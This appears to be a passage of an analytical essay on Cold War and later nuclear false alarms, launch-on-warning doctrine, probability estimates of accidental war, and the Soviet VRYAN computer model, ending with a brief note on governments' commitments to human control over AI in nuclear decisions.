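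Gates dated Brzezinski's story to November 9, 1979, and many writers have followed him, but the date is doubtful. The story takes place in the middle of the night, and published chronologies put the November alarm at 8:50 in the morning. The alarm of June 3, 1980, began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call that night and found it "eerie." The number 2,200 also looks like a product of the June fault, which wrote 2s in place of zeros, although 250 does not. Brzezinski may well have told the story accurately, with Gates attaching it to the wrong alarm.

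Whichever date is correct, the story is a second-hand recollection printed more than 15 years later. If the story is broadly right, it reveals a weakness missing from Brown's account. Duty officers had grounds for doubt almost at once, but the White House heard about the missiles several minutes before it heard about the doubts. Carter could have received a call about 2,200 missiles when the officers nearest the sensors already suspected there were none.

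### The failed chip, June 1980

On June 3, 1980, a display in Omaha showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then ICBMs appeared on the Omaha display, and later submarine-launched missiles appeared on a display at the Pentagon.

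NORAD's own screens showed nothing because the fault was downstream of them, in a multiplexer that turned the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, the multiplexer constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When a 46-cent integrated circuit failed, some of the zeros turned into 2s. The errors appeared in random parts of the message and affected different command posts at different times.

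Engineers already had standard ways to detect such errors. The sender calculates a short check number from the contents of a message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the two results differ, the message changed on the way. NORAD's filler messages had no such check, as Borning points out. NORAD's officers also couldn't see what their system was sending out, so when officers in Omaha called about incoming missiles, NORAD's officers could report only what their sensors showed.

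Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and the posts' displays showed different attacks. The response took much longer to wind down. According to a Pentagon fact sheet in the National Security Archive, the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and the bomber alert ended one minute later. Borning writes that the alert ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, but that figure may measure only one part of the episode.

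The Pentagon's duty officer had called that conference to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference automatically triggered other preparations. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

NORAD left its equipment in the same configuration to see whether the error would return. It returned on the afternoon of June 6, three days after the first false alarm, and the Omaha display showed 2,000 ICBMs. The bomber crews started their engines again. GAO lists this alarm as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says that officers contained it below that level. Hart and Goldwater do not list a conference for it either.

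The crews had to respond a second time because the duty officer in Omaha had instructions to alert them at any indication of attack. The rule made sense because bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape, and an order to start engines is easy to reverse. But it also meant that crews began responding before anyone had assessed the warning. The Strategic Air Command afterwards told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

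NORAD added error checks, stopped using the attack format for line tests, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. In the meantime, the command posts kept a secure telephone line open between them, an arrangement called Voice Tell. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed on to Brown, the line would let officers override false computer indications.

Several laboratories examined the chip, and the investigation concluded that it was to blame, but engineers never had complete proof. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark next to the sentence.

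### Petrov's five missiles, September 1983

Soviet warning computers had failed too, but the story became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a satellite warning center south of Moscow. His computers showed that the United States had launched one ICBM, and then four more. They rated the warning at the highest level of reliability. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had hit the satellite's sensors at an unusual angle and looked like missile engines.

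We know his reasoning mainly from interviews he gave years later, in which he stressed different things. His best-known reason was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, which he believed the military had rushed into service. He mentioned that ground radars had found nothing, but they could not have detected missiles until some minutes after the satellite alarm, so this helps confirm that his decision was right more than it explains why he made it. He described a gut feeling too, and said he had never been certain.

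Accounts also conflict on what Petrov's decision prevented. Popular versions say he saved the world. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have started or averted a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. The Russian government had an interest in making its controls look sound, but the point is reasonable, because Petrov did not command any missiles and officers above him would probably have waited for radar confirmation. By reporting a false alarm, he kept an apparently reliable warning from leaders who would have had very little time to think about it, though nobody can know how they would have responded.

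Political tension was high that month. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, and NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. Petrov's case therefore counts somewhat against Borning's expectation that officers would be less willing to suspect the computer in a period of tension. But it is only one officer's decision, and another officer on duty that night might have passed the warning on.

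### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Russian radars detected a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. The Arms Control Association describes it as a weather rocket that looked like the initial phase of an American nuclear attack. The rocket carried instruments for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

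Unlike the other four alarms, this one came from a real rocket, which the radars measured correctly. The mistake was about the rocket's purpose. A single missile launched from a submarine in northern waters could, in theory, explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack. The crews therefore could not dismiss a lone rocket the way Petrov had dismissed five reported missiles as too few for a real attack. Radar tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen after about 24 minutes.

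President Boris Yeltsin said that the launch had led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system. If so, this alarm went further up the chain of command than any of the American ones. The main evidence is his own statement, and some commentators at the time suspected that he was exaggerating to draw attention away from the war in Chechnya, which was going badly. Even if his account was accurate, he had only switched on the equipment that lets a president give an order, which is several steps short of giving one.

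### What gave the officers reason to doubt

| Alarm | Second sensor | Conflicting displays | Implausible pattern | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | No warning satellites yet | None reported | None reported | Khrushchev was in New York |
| Test data, 1979 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Yes, within a minute | No, it looked like a full attack | Strained, but no direct crisis |
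| Failed chip, 1980 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Yes, between command posts | Yes, the numbers changed at random | Strained after the invasion of Afghanistan, but no direct crisis |
| Petrov, 1983 | Radars showed nothing, but only later | None reported | Yes, only five missiles | Very tense |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Little is public | None reported | Partly, one rocket flying away from Russia | Calm |

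Checking a second sensor was the best of these safeguards because it did not require guessing what an enemy would do. The simulated attack in 1979 was realistic, so no other technical evidence could have exposed the error quickly. The check worked because the satellites' data reached Omaha and the Pentagon without going through NORAD's computers.

An implausible attack pattern is weaker evidence of a false alarm. Officers who expect a massive attack will tend to dismiss a small one, and an enemy who knows this could begin with a few missiles. Judging an alarm by its pattern can also fail in both directions, as the realistic display of 1979 and the single rocket of 1995 show.

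Hart and Goldwater worried that a real attack might follow a false alarm. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with real missiles right after false data. Officers who learn to distrust their screens will reject false warnings sooner, but may also take longer to believe a true one.

### Whether any of this came close to war

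Borning judged that the United States had been "nowhere near to launching its missiles" in 1979 and 1980, and he said most reviewers agreed. The senators reached the same conclusion about June 1980, and Brown told Carter that the November alarm was reassuring overall. In later advice on answering the press, which the National Security Archive has published, Brown added that the Pentagon had built human safeguards into the system because the automated parts would sometimes produce misleading information.

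Sagan is much less reassured in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the Archive summarizes. He argues that the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. He also thinks that officials preferred blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape to admitting that they had designed and managed the system badly.

Good evidence supports that second charge. On March 14, 1980, Hartinger wrote that "stringent safeguards" now prevented a repetition of the November alarm. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that test data had passed into the warning system as real twice the week before. On March 5 a radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one, and on March 6 an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers recognized both errors immediately. In the second case, NORAD had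 told everyone about the test 72 hours in advance and had an open voice line to all the users. The new precautions helped people catch the error, but they had not stopped test data from entering the system as real again within four months of the November alarm.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, worried about what a false warning could lead to. He thought the American option to launch while under attack, which entered war planning in the late 1970s, weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. He also wrote that warning failures continued after 1980, although they did not lead to alerts. GAO reported in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

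These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Borning was judging what had happened, and the documents support him. The sensors detected no missiles, the officers doubted the data within minutes, and nobody called a missile attack conference. Sagan and Blair were asking how safe the system would be in other circumstances. The good outcomes of 1979 and 1980 are weak evidence of that, because no crisis was under way and the faults happened to leave the direct sensor feeds intact. These cases also cannot establish how likely an alarm is to be real, or how one side's alert may provoke the other.

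### What a single merged picture would hide

In June 1980 the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so an officer could see at a glance that the computer was counting missiles that no sensor had detected. Data fusion software can prevent that comparison by merging the readings before the officer sees them.

If one source reports 200 missiles and another reports none, the software has to resolve the conflict. It might accept the report from the source with the better record, treat the one reporting none as broken, or show 200 missiles with a lower level of confidence. Any of these may be reasonable, but an officer who receives only the result can't tell that one of the two sources reported no missiles. The merging step can also go wrong by itself, as the radar computer did on March 5, 1980.

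Faults that arise after the data are merged are even harder to catch. The chip corrupted NORAD's messages after the analysis was complete, so a better analysis would have made no difference. If Omaha had received only NORAD's finished picture, its officers would have had to judge the warning from the odd numbers on the screen and what NORAD told them by telephone, without sensor readings of their own.

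Borning saw benefits as well as dangers in data fusion. He quotes a defense-industry manager who said that manual methods could no longer handle the volume and variety of the data. Well-designed software could also do better than a tired officer at 2:30 in the morning. If the satellites had detected no launch, it could immediately give that fact heavy weight and mark the warning as doubtful.

Separate displays also have a drawback. GAO found in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those of other commands processed data differently, so two posts might disagree even when every sensor was working. Giving all the computers the same software would end those disagreements, but then a single programming error could put the same false attack on every screen. It is probably better to merge the data but also show officers the separate readings, with at least one feed that bypasses the merging computer.

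Current upgrades make this choice more urgent. The United States has followed its Cold War warning satellites with a newer infrared system, SBIRS, and is building its successor, Next-Generation OPIR. It is also adding many smaller satellites in lower orbits, meant to keep tracking a missile after its engine burns out. More satellites give officers more views of the same event and make the loss of any one less serious. But all of them detect heat, so they cannot replace radar. They also produce far more data than people can compare by eye, which strengthens the case for merging it automatically.

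Russia's previous warning satellites had stopped working by the time it began launching a new series, called Tundra, in November 2015. For some months it had only radars to warn of a missile attack, so its officers could not have checked a radar alarm against a satellite.

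## Launch on warning and the minutes left for doubt

A president who doubts a warning can wait for more evidence. More sensors will report within a few minutes, and within half an hour it will be clear whether the attack is real, because any real warheads will have exploded. Under launch on warning, the president gives up most of that time and fires retaliatory missiles on sensor evidence, before any warhead has exploded. A state that instead rides out an attack retaliates only after people have confirmed that warheads have landed.

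### Why silos create pressure to launch

A missile silo cannot move, and the enemy knows where it is. For years its main protection was that long-range missiles usually missed by too much to destroy it. Borning lists an accuracy of 1,300 meters for the old American Titan II and 280 meters for a version of the Minuteman III, and Soviet missiles improved by a similar factor. An attacker with accurate missiles might destroy most of the other side's missiles in their silos, unless they had already been launched.

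Submarines at sea and bombers in the air do not have this problem, but American doctrine in the 1980s required that silo missiles, submarines and bombers each be capable of retaliation. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its warheads on land, so its leaders had more to lose by waiting.

In 1983 the Reagan administration gave up looking for a safer way to base its new MX missile and proposed putting it in existing silos. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the missile would be vulnerable there "only if we ride out the attack." When the senators asked whether the United States was therefore moving toward an early launch, both men refused to say.

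The command system is a second weak point. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal could disable the other's command system. Submarines would survive such an attack, but their crews might never receive an order. A leader who fears this has a reason to act early even if every silo would survive.

### Thirty minutes, step by step

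Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, worked out a timeline for the American system. Marsh was a Navy lieutenant writing a master's thesis, and her figures are estimates. For an ICBM with a flight time of 30 minutes, they come to this:

| Step | Minutes it takes | Minutes since the enemy's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and computers report it | 2 | 2 |
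| The system classes it as a threat | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Radars detect the missiles | 3 to 7 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD's commander gives his assessment | 0.5 | 6 to 10 |
| Staff brief the president, who decides | 14 to 21 | 24 to 27 |
| Staff transmit the order and crews launch | 3 to 6 | 30 |

The president has whatever time the other steps leave. If transmission and launch take three minutes, he has 17 to 21 minutes to decide. Marsh thought six minutes more realistic, because the people carrying out the order would be shocked and confused, which would leave the president 14 to 18.

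Even these figures are probably generous. Marsh assumed that communications would work until the missiles landed and that the radars would detect an ICBM within 10 minutes. Borning says detection could take up to 15 minutes. If it took that long, the president would have only about 8 to 12 minutes.

In 2018, Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gave a much lower estimate. Blair wrote that in some situations the head of Strategic Command might take as little as 30 seconds to brief the president, who might then have to decide in six minutes or less. In some exercises and real incidents, none of the president's main advisers joined the call in time. Blair agrees with Marsh about the last step, from decision to launch. Checking the president's code takes a few seconds, preparing and sending the order takes a couple of minutes, and the underground crews need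 little more than a minute. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision.

Marsh found that the president would have at most three minutes to decide how to respond to a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight time, and none if the launch sequence took six minutes. A submarine closer to the coast, or a missile on a low path that radars detect later, would reduce the time further.

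The most time that can be cut from this schedule is the three to seven minutes spent waiting for radar. Marsh therefore separated two policies that other writers often treat as one. She used "launch on warning" for firing on evidence from one kind of sensor and "launch under attack" for firing only after a second kind had confirmed it. Both are launch on warning in the broader sense, because the missiles leave before anything has exploded. Skipping the radar gives the president a little more time in an ICBM attack and may provide all the time he has in a submarine attack.

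### How likely an alarm is to be real

How far a leader should believe an alarm depends on how common false alarms are compared with attacks. The following numbers are illustrative. A warning system produces two serious false alarms a year and detects a real attack with probability 0.99, and the chance of an attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000. The expected number of false alarms per year is then 2 and the expected number of true ones is 0.00099, so

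probability that an alarm is real = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 2) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 percent

Now suppose there is a crisis, and the chance of an attack within the week is 5 percent. The expected number of false alarms in a week is 2/52, or 0.0385. The expected number of true ones is 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.0495, so

probability that an alarm is real = 0.0495 / (0.0495 + 0.0385) ≈ 0.56, or 56 percent

The screen shows the same thing in both cases. Only the leader's estimate of the danger changes, and that estimate is a guess. If he puts the chance of an attack that week at 1 percent, the alarm has a 20 percent chance of being real. If he puts it at 20 percent, the alarm has an 84 percent chance of being real. The example assumes that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis. That may be optimistic, because Borning expected that further human and mechanical errors could occur once forces were on alert.

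Confirmation by a second sensor greatly raises the probability that an alarm is real. Suppose the second sensor also detects 99 percent of attacks and falsely confirms only 1 in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. The table gives the probability with one sensor, then when both sensors report an attack. The last row assumes that one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both, such as an error in a computer that processes both signals.

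| Evidence | Calm year | Crisis week |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.05% | 56% |
| Two independent sensors | 33% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault | 0.5% | 93% |

In a calm year, the shared fault removes nearly all the benefit of the second sensor. It causes almost all the remaining false alarms, so making that sensor ten times less likely to give a false confirmation would hardly change the last row. To reduce false alarms much further, engineers would have to separate the two sensors.

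The second sensor is also useful when it detects nothing. If working radars show no missiles by the time an attack should be visible, the probability of a real attack in the crisis week falls from 56 percent to just over 1 percent. To get that information, the president has to wait three to seven minutes for radar.

Officers may be least willing to wait in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that the United States and Russia require warnings from two kinds of sensor in normal times but only one when tension is high. According to their *Appendix and Supplement*, officers in a crisis would also treat the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a sign of attack. This makes some sense, because a real attacker might well begin by blinding the radars, but a radar that had merely broken down could then support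 a false alarm.

Borning thought that a state with a launch-on-warning policy would almost certainly activate it only in a crisis. He objected that this would amount to admitting distrust of the warning system, and would put the policy into effect just when the greatest caution was necessary. An alarm is far more likely to be real in a crisis, which gives the practice some support. But in the example, with one sensor, 44 percent of crisis alarms would still be false.

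### How sure a leader would have to be

Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, C the cost of launching in error, and B the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. Launching has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × B. Launching is the better choice only if

*p* > C / (B + C)

The two losses are unlikely to be equal. If they were, the threshold would be 50 percent, and the single-sensor alarm in the crisis week would pass it. A president who launches in error starts a nuclear war. If the attack is real, the war has already started and launching would not stop the incoming warheads, but by waiting he loses missiles in their silos and perhaps some of his ability to command.

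If C is 20 times B, the threshold is about 95 percent. In the crisis week, warnings from two independent sensors exceed the threshold, but warnings from two sensors with a shared fault do not. Secure submarines make B smaller because the president can still retaliate after losing every silo. If they reduce B until C is 2,000 times as large, the threshold rises to 99.95 percent, and even warnings from two independent sensors fall short at 99.92 percent.

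Much of the dispute over launch on warning is about the size of B. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues from published figures on missile accuracy and silo strength that American silo missiles would survive a first strike. By its count, the United States might even have more weapons per target after the attack than before it. If that is right, B is close to zero and the president gains almost nothing by hurrying. Steinbruner's estimate suggests a larger B, since surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. A state could lower B by making its communications harder to destroy.

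The formula only covers a leader who has already received an alarm. Defenders of launch on warning are mostly concerned with an earlier moment, when an enemy is considering an attack. An enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack, so the policy might make an attack less likely. That benefit depends on what the enemy believes, so a president can have it without intending to launch on warning.

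### Estimates of accidental war

Marsh found six threat assessment conferences in NORAD's records for 1977 to 1983, all of them in 1978, 1979 and 1980. She took this as roughly one false alarm a year. She reasoned that if the president fired on the evidence of one kind of sensor, the average wait for an accidental war would be at least a year. It would probably be much longer, because an unconfirmed alarm would have to last long enough to persuade him. Her count of false alarms was too high, because the March 1980 conference concerned real Soviet missiles on a training flight.

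Marsh judged an accidental war not very probable if the president waited for warnings from two kinds of sensor, because two false alarms would have to overlap by at least three minutes and roughly agree on where the missiles came from and where they would land. Suppose that false alarms occur at random once a year and last ten minutes each. One would then begin during another about once in 50,000 years. But if one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both kinds of sensor, both would give false alarms together about once a century.

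In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 percent of the time during a lengthy crisis. They assumed a launch-on-warning posture, reasoning that there would otherwise be almost no time to decide, and cited evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced to adopt one.

In models of this kind, an alarm becomes dangerous when officers fail to resolve it before the deadline for launching. If the time they need follows an exponential distribution with an average of *y* minutes, and they have *w* minutes, the chance that a given alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). NORAD held 255 conferences about possible threats in 1983. At that rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 21. If officers took one minute on average, an invented figure, and had three minutes available,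 the chance that at least one alarm would be unresolved at the deadline is about two in three. With six minutes, it is about 5 percent. An estimate like 50 percent can therefore change greatly if the assumed times are wrong by a few minutes.

Marsh had already criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and for assuming that retaliation followed automatically when time ran out. The number of these conferences had risen from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, but she attributed this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Her second objection is more important, because a president facing an unresolved alarm at the deadline must decide whether to launch or wait. The 50 percent figure is best read as the chance that a president would have to make that decision during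 a long crisis, under the assumptions of Wallace and colleagues.

Barrett and colleagues added the chance of a crisis and the chance that leaders would decline to launch. They estimated the annual risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia at 2 percent on average, with a median of 0.9 percent and a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. When they assumed leaders would believe a warning only during a crisis, the average fell to 1 percent and the lower end of the range to 0.001 percent. They also assumed false alarms had remained about as frequent as in 1977 to 1983. They advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

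One of those trends is that giving officers longer to recognize a false alarm lowers the risk, even with no improvement in the sensors. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that their missiles took as long to arrive as ICBMs, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If only one did, it fell to 0.5 percent.

### Garwin's proposal and the argument over keeping the option

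Richard Garwin, a physicist and defense consultant, proposed a system that could launch missiles reliably under attack. As Borning describes it, the government would switch it on only if American submarines had become vulnerable. The decision to launch would rest on evidence from several infrared satellites, without waiting for radar or explosions to confirm it. The response would be entirely predetermined, so the president and the Secretary of Defense would judge only whether a massive attack was under way. If they judged that it was, the system would launch about 50 Minuteman III missiles.

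Garwin tried to limit the damage from a mistake. The missiles could fly unarmed until crews sent an encrypted command to arm them. Firing only 50 would leave most of the force in its silos. He calculated that random signals would almost never match a valid launch code, and that even if 1,000 candidate signals arrived every minute, the risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

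Much of this plan makes sense under the decision rule. Garwin wanted the system only when the loss of submarines had made B large, and he used unarmed missiles to make C small. Borning accepted the calculation about random codes as correct in a narrow sense but called it very misleading because it left out everything else that might go wrong. The plan also relied on a single kind of sensor, the kind that raised Petrov's alarm. Unarmed missiles might not keep C small, because the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and could fire back before anyone in Washington had decided whether to arm them.

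Garwin's plan kept a person in the loop, but the president could not have adjusted the response. He could have overridden the system only by denying that there was an attack.

American officials usually described launch on warning as an option they had no obligation to use. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command told Congress that it was useful because "the enemy cannot be certain it will not be used." The Soviet position was no clearer. Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov denied in March 1983 that his country was adopting the policy, but the Pentagon reported that Soviet forces practiced launching under tight time limits.

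Blair thought official descriptions of the policy were a poor guide to what would happen. He testified that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning" because the military had little confidence it could absorb an attack and still retaliate. In 2018 he quoted General Butler, the former commander in Omaha, who said the system was "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack." Blair called this "jamming" the president. Everyone in the chain works through a checklist that leads to an immediate launch and expects the president to authorize it.

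Both accounts can be true. Ellis was describing the president's authority, including the authority to wait, and Blair was describing the habits of the organization around him. Blair campaigned for major changes to the launch procedure, so he had an interest in persuading people, but Butler had commanded the forces. If Blair and Butler are right, a president who wanted to wait would have to resist pressure from his own staff as well as the computers' warning, with perhaps six minutes to do it.

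### Johnson v. Secretary of Defense

With the support of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Weinberger in San Francisco over the policy. He argued that a launch on warning would start a nuclear war before Congress could declare one. He also argued that because the president would have no time to decide, the policy unlawfully handed the president's powers to subordinates or to a computer.

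In July 1984 the district court dismissed the case as a political question that courts are not competent to decide. *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985) is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's transcript of the appeal. In it, the government's lawyer, John Penrose, did not defend the policy's merits. He said the issue was whether the policy belonged before a court at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision." When he argued that Congress had approved any such capability by paying for it, a judge answered that appropriating money is not approval.

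Penrose's argument about submarines was stronger. A missile fired from a submarine off Washington might land in three minutes, and he argued that the Constitution could not forbid the government to build a response that would make an enemy hesitate. The judges were sympathetic to this argument, but also to Johnson's main worry. One said he tended to accept at face value that such short flight times might leave no opportunity for human judgment, and that the country might respond to an attack that had not happened.

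Johnson struggled to prove that the policy existed because of the same ambiguity that Ellis valued as a deterrent. His lawyer relied on public statements and did not plan to ask officers what their orders were. *The State* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that in November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal on new grounds, finding no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning and noting that federal courts may not give advisory opinions.

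In 1988 Judge Beezer wrote an appeal opinion on a California resident's challenge to launch on warning. Launch on warning remained an option, and Blair was still describing it thirty years later.

### American, Russian and Chinese postures

President Obama directed the Pentagon to reduce its reliance on launch on warning and to look for ways to give the president more time. According to Blair, exercises continued to put the president under the same pressure. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration kept the ability to launch under attack but said the United States did not rely on it, because its forces could withstand a first strike. If the administration was right, a president has little reason to hurry. Yet both the United States and Russia keep their silo missiles ready to fire within minutes, a condition that the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Miscalculation*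 calls hair-trigger alert.

Russia is more open about the option in the revised nuclear doctrine that President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024. One of the conditions that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons is reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched against it or its allies. The doctrine permits but does not require a launch on warning, and it does not define which sensors must agree before the information counts as reliable.

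China long planned to ride out an attack before retaliating, with a small force and most of its warheads stored apart from the missiles. It has since built more than 300 new silos, which gives its leaders the same problem of fixed targets that the superpowers had in the 1980s. In its December 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon wrote that China was adopting a posture called "early warning counterstrike," in which it would fire after a warning and before the first explosion. The Pentagon expected people to staff the command posts involved. This is a rival's assessment. China still officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and a launch on warning would be consistent with that promise only if the warning was true.

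## Machines that judge an enemy's intentions and advise on action

A leader needs an estimate of how likely an attack is before any alarm sounds. Intelligence officers make this estimate because sensors cannot, and in the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began using a computer to help.

### The KGB's index of relative power

The fullest public account of this computer model is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report that the government partly declassified in 2015. It says the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and had it running by 1979. The model's name, VRYAN, abbreviated the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack."

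The model reportedly used 40,000 weighted items of data on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program reduced all this to a single number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

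The experts believed the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, and preferred a margin of 70. They would consider it dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 its score in the model was 45. The Politburo, the small group that ruled the country, reportedly received results once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the Politburo that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, a preemptive Soviet attack would follow within a few weeks. But the Advisory Board found no military plan tied to the model, no evidence that the Politburo had prepared to act on the results, and no clear sign of how much the model influenced the Politburo.

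The KGB inferred American intentions from VRYAN's measurements of strength, assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. A shrinking Soviet budget could therefore bring the index closer to the danger line even if American intentions had not changed. A Politburo member who doubted the warning would have had to challenge that assumption, because he could hardly check 40,000 pieces of data.

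He might also have been inclined to trust it. Almost all top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the Advisory Board suspected that a seemingly scientific number appealed to them. The KGB had also told the Politburo that it could not assess the balance of power without such a model.

### How the search for signs of attack fed the fear

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. He made warning of an attack their top priority, and KGB officers abroad began looking for signs of one in what became known as Operation RYAN. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents the East German secret police's records of the operation. In a February 1983 telegram to London, the KGB set 20 tasks, including checking how much blood the blood banks held and watching the people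 who would make nuclear decisions. By the middle of the decade the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators, some of which concerned activity in the White House parking lot.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called the operation a "vicious circle." Moscow required its officers to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. In November 1983, according to Gordievsky, Moscow also wrongly told its offices in Western Europe that American bases had gone on alert, and suggested that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

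A long list of indicators can mislead even when every report is accurate, because the indicators may share a single cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000 and that officers see ten indicators, each twice as likely to appear before an attack as at other times. If the ten are independent, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability of an attack to about 9 percent. But if a single military exercise could explain all ten, they amount to one piece of evidence, the odds only double, and the probability is 0.02 percent.

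Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign in the East German records that either service had given the indicators numerical weights or decided how many would mean an attack. This fits the Advisory Board's account, in which the weights were part of the index of national power. It is unclear whether the agents' reports ever reached a computer in usable form. The records mention software problems that nobody seems to have solved, and Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, doubted that Soviet plans for computers would succeed.

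Some of the officials in charge saw that the indicators could mislead them. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, talked to Wolf about "the problem of not getting deceived" by them. Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis.

### Whether the war scare was real

In November 1983 NATO held the exercise Able Archer 83, in which its headquarters rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike and that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger." The CIA (1997) also judged that the fear was closer to genuine than to propaganda. The National Security Archive lists features of the exercise that Moscow could have misread, including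 new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and radio-silent flights that brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe during the larger series of maneuvers.

Several historians think this account is badly exaggerated. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries and found that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer. He argues that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise concealed an attack and never considered striking first. Miles names Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass and Vojtech Mastny among the other doubters. In July 1981, two months after launching RYAN, Andropov privately told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

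The dispute continues partly because important records are still secret. Jones (2017), in *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed*, noted that the most comprehensive British report on the episode remained classified, and thought that new documents might make the episode look even more dangerous. The skeptic he was answering very much doubted that they would.

The doubters have the better evidence on RYAN itself. The KGB did not create a special division to run it until July 1984, and East German collection began in earnest only in 1985. KGB officers were already gathering indicators in 1983, but the organization meant to analyze them barely existed. VRYAN may have been running by then, although the Advisory Board's description of it rests on intelligence reports that the public cannot check. Gordievsky also reported a large computer model of the balance of power, but he placed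 it in the Ministry of Defense. It seems fairly safe to conclude that Soviet officials built such a model and took it seriously, but the claim that it brought them close to war is much less certain.

### What is known about AI in nuclear command today

VRYAN was an early decision-support system, a type of software that sorts information or proposes options but leaves the formal decision to a person. Governments' public promises about AI mostly concern that final decision. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the five recognized nuclear powers, along with India and Pakistan, have said in some form that people will keep control of it, but Israel and North Korea have not. China made the commitment publicly, together with the United States, in November 2024.

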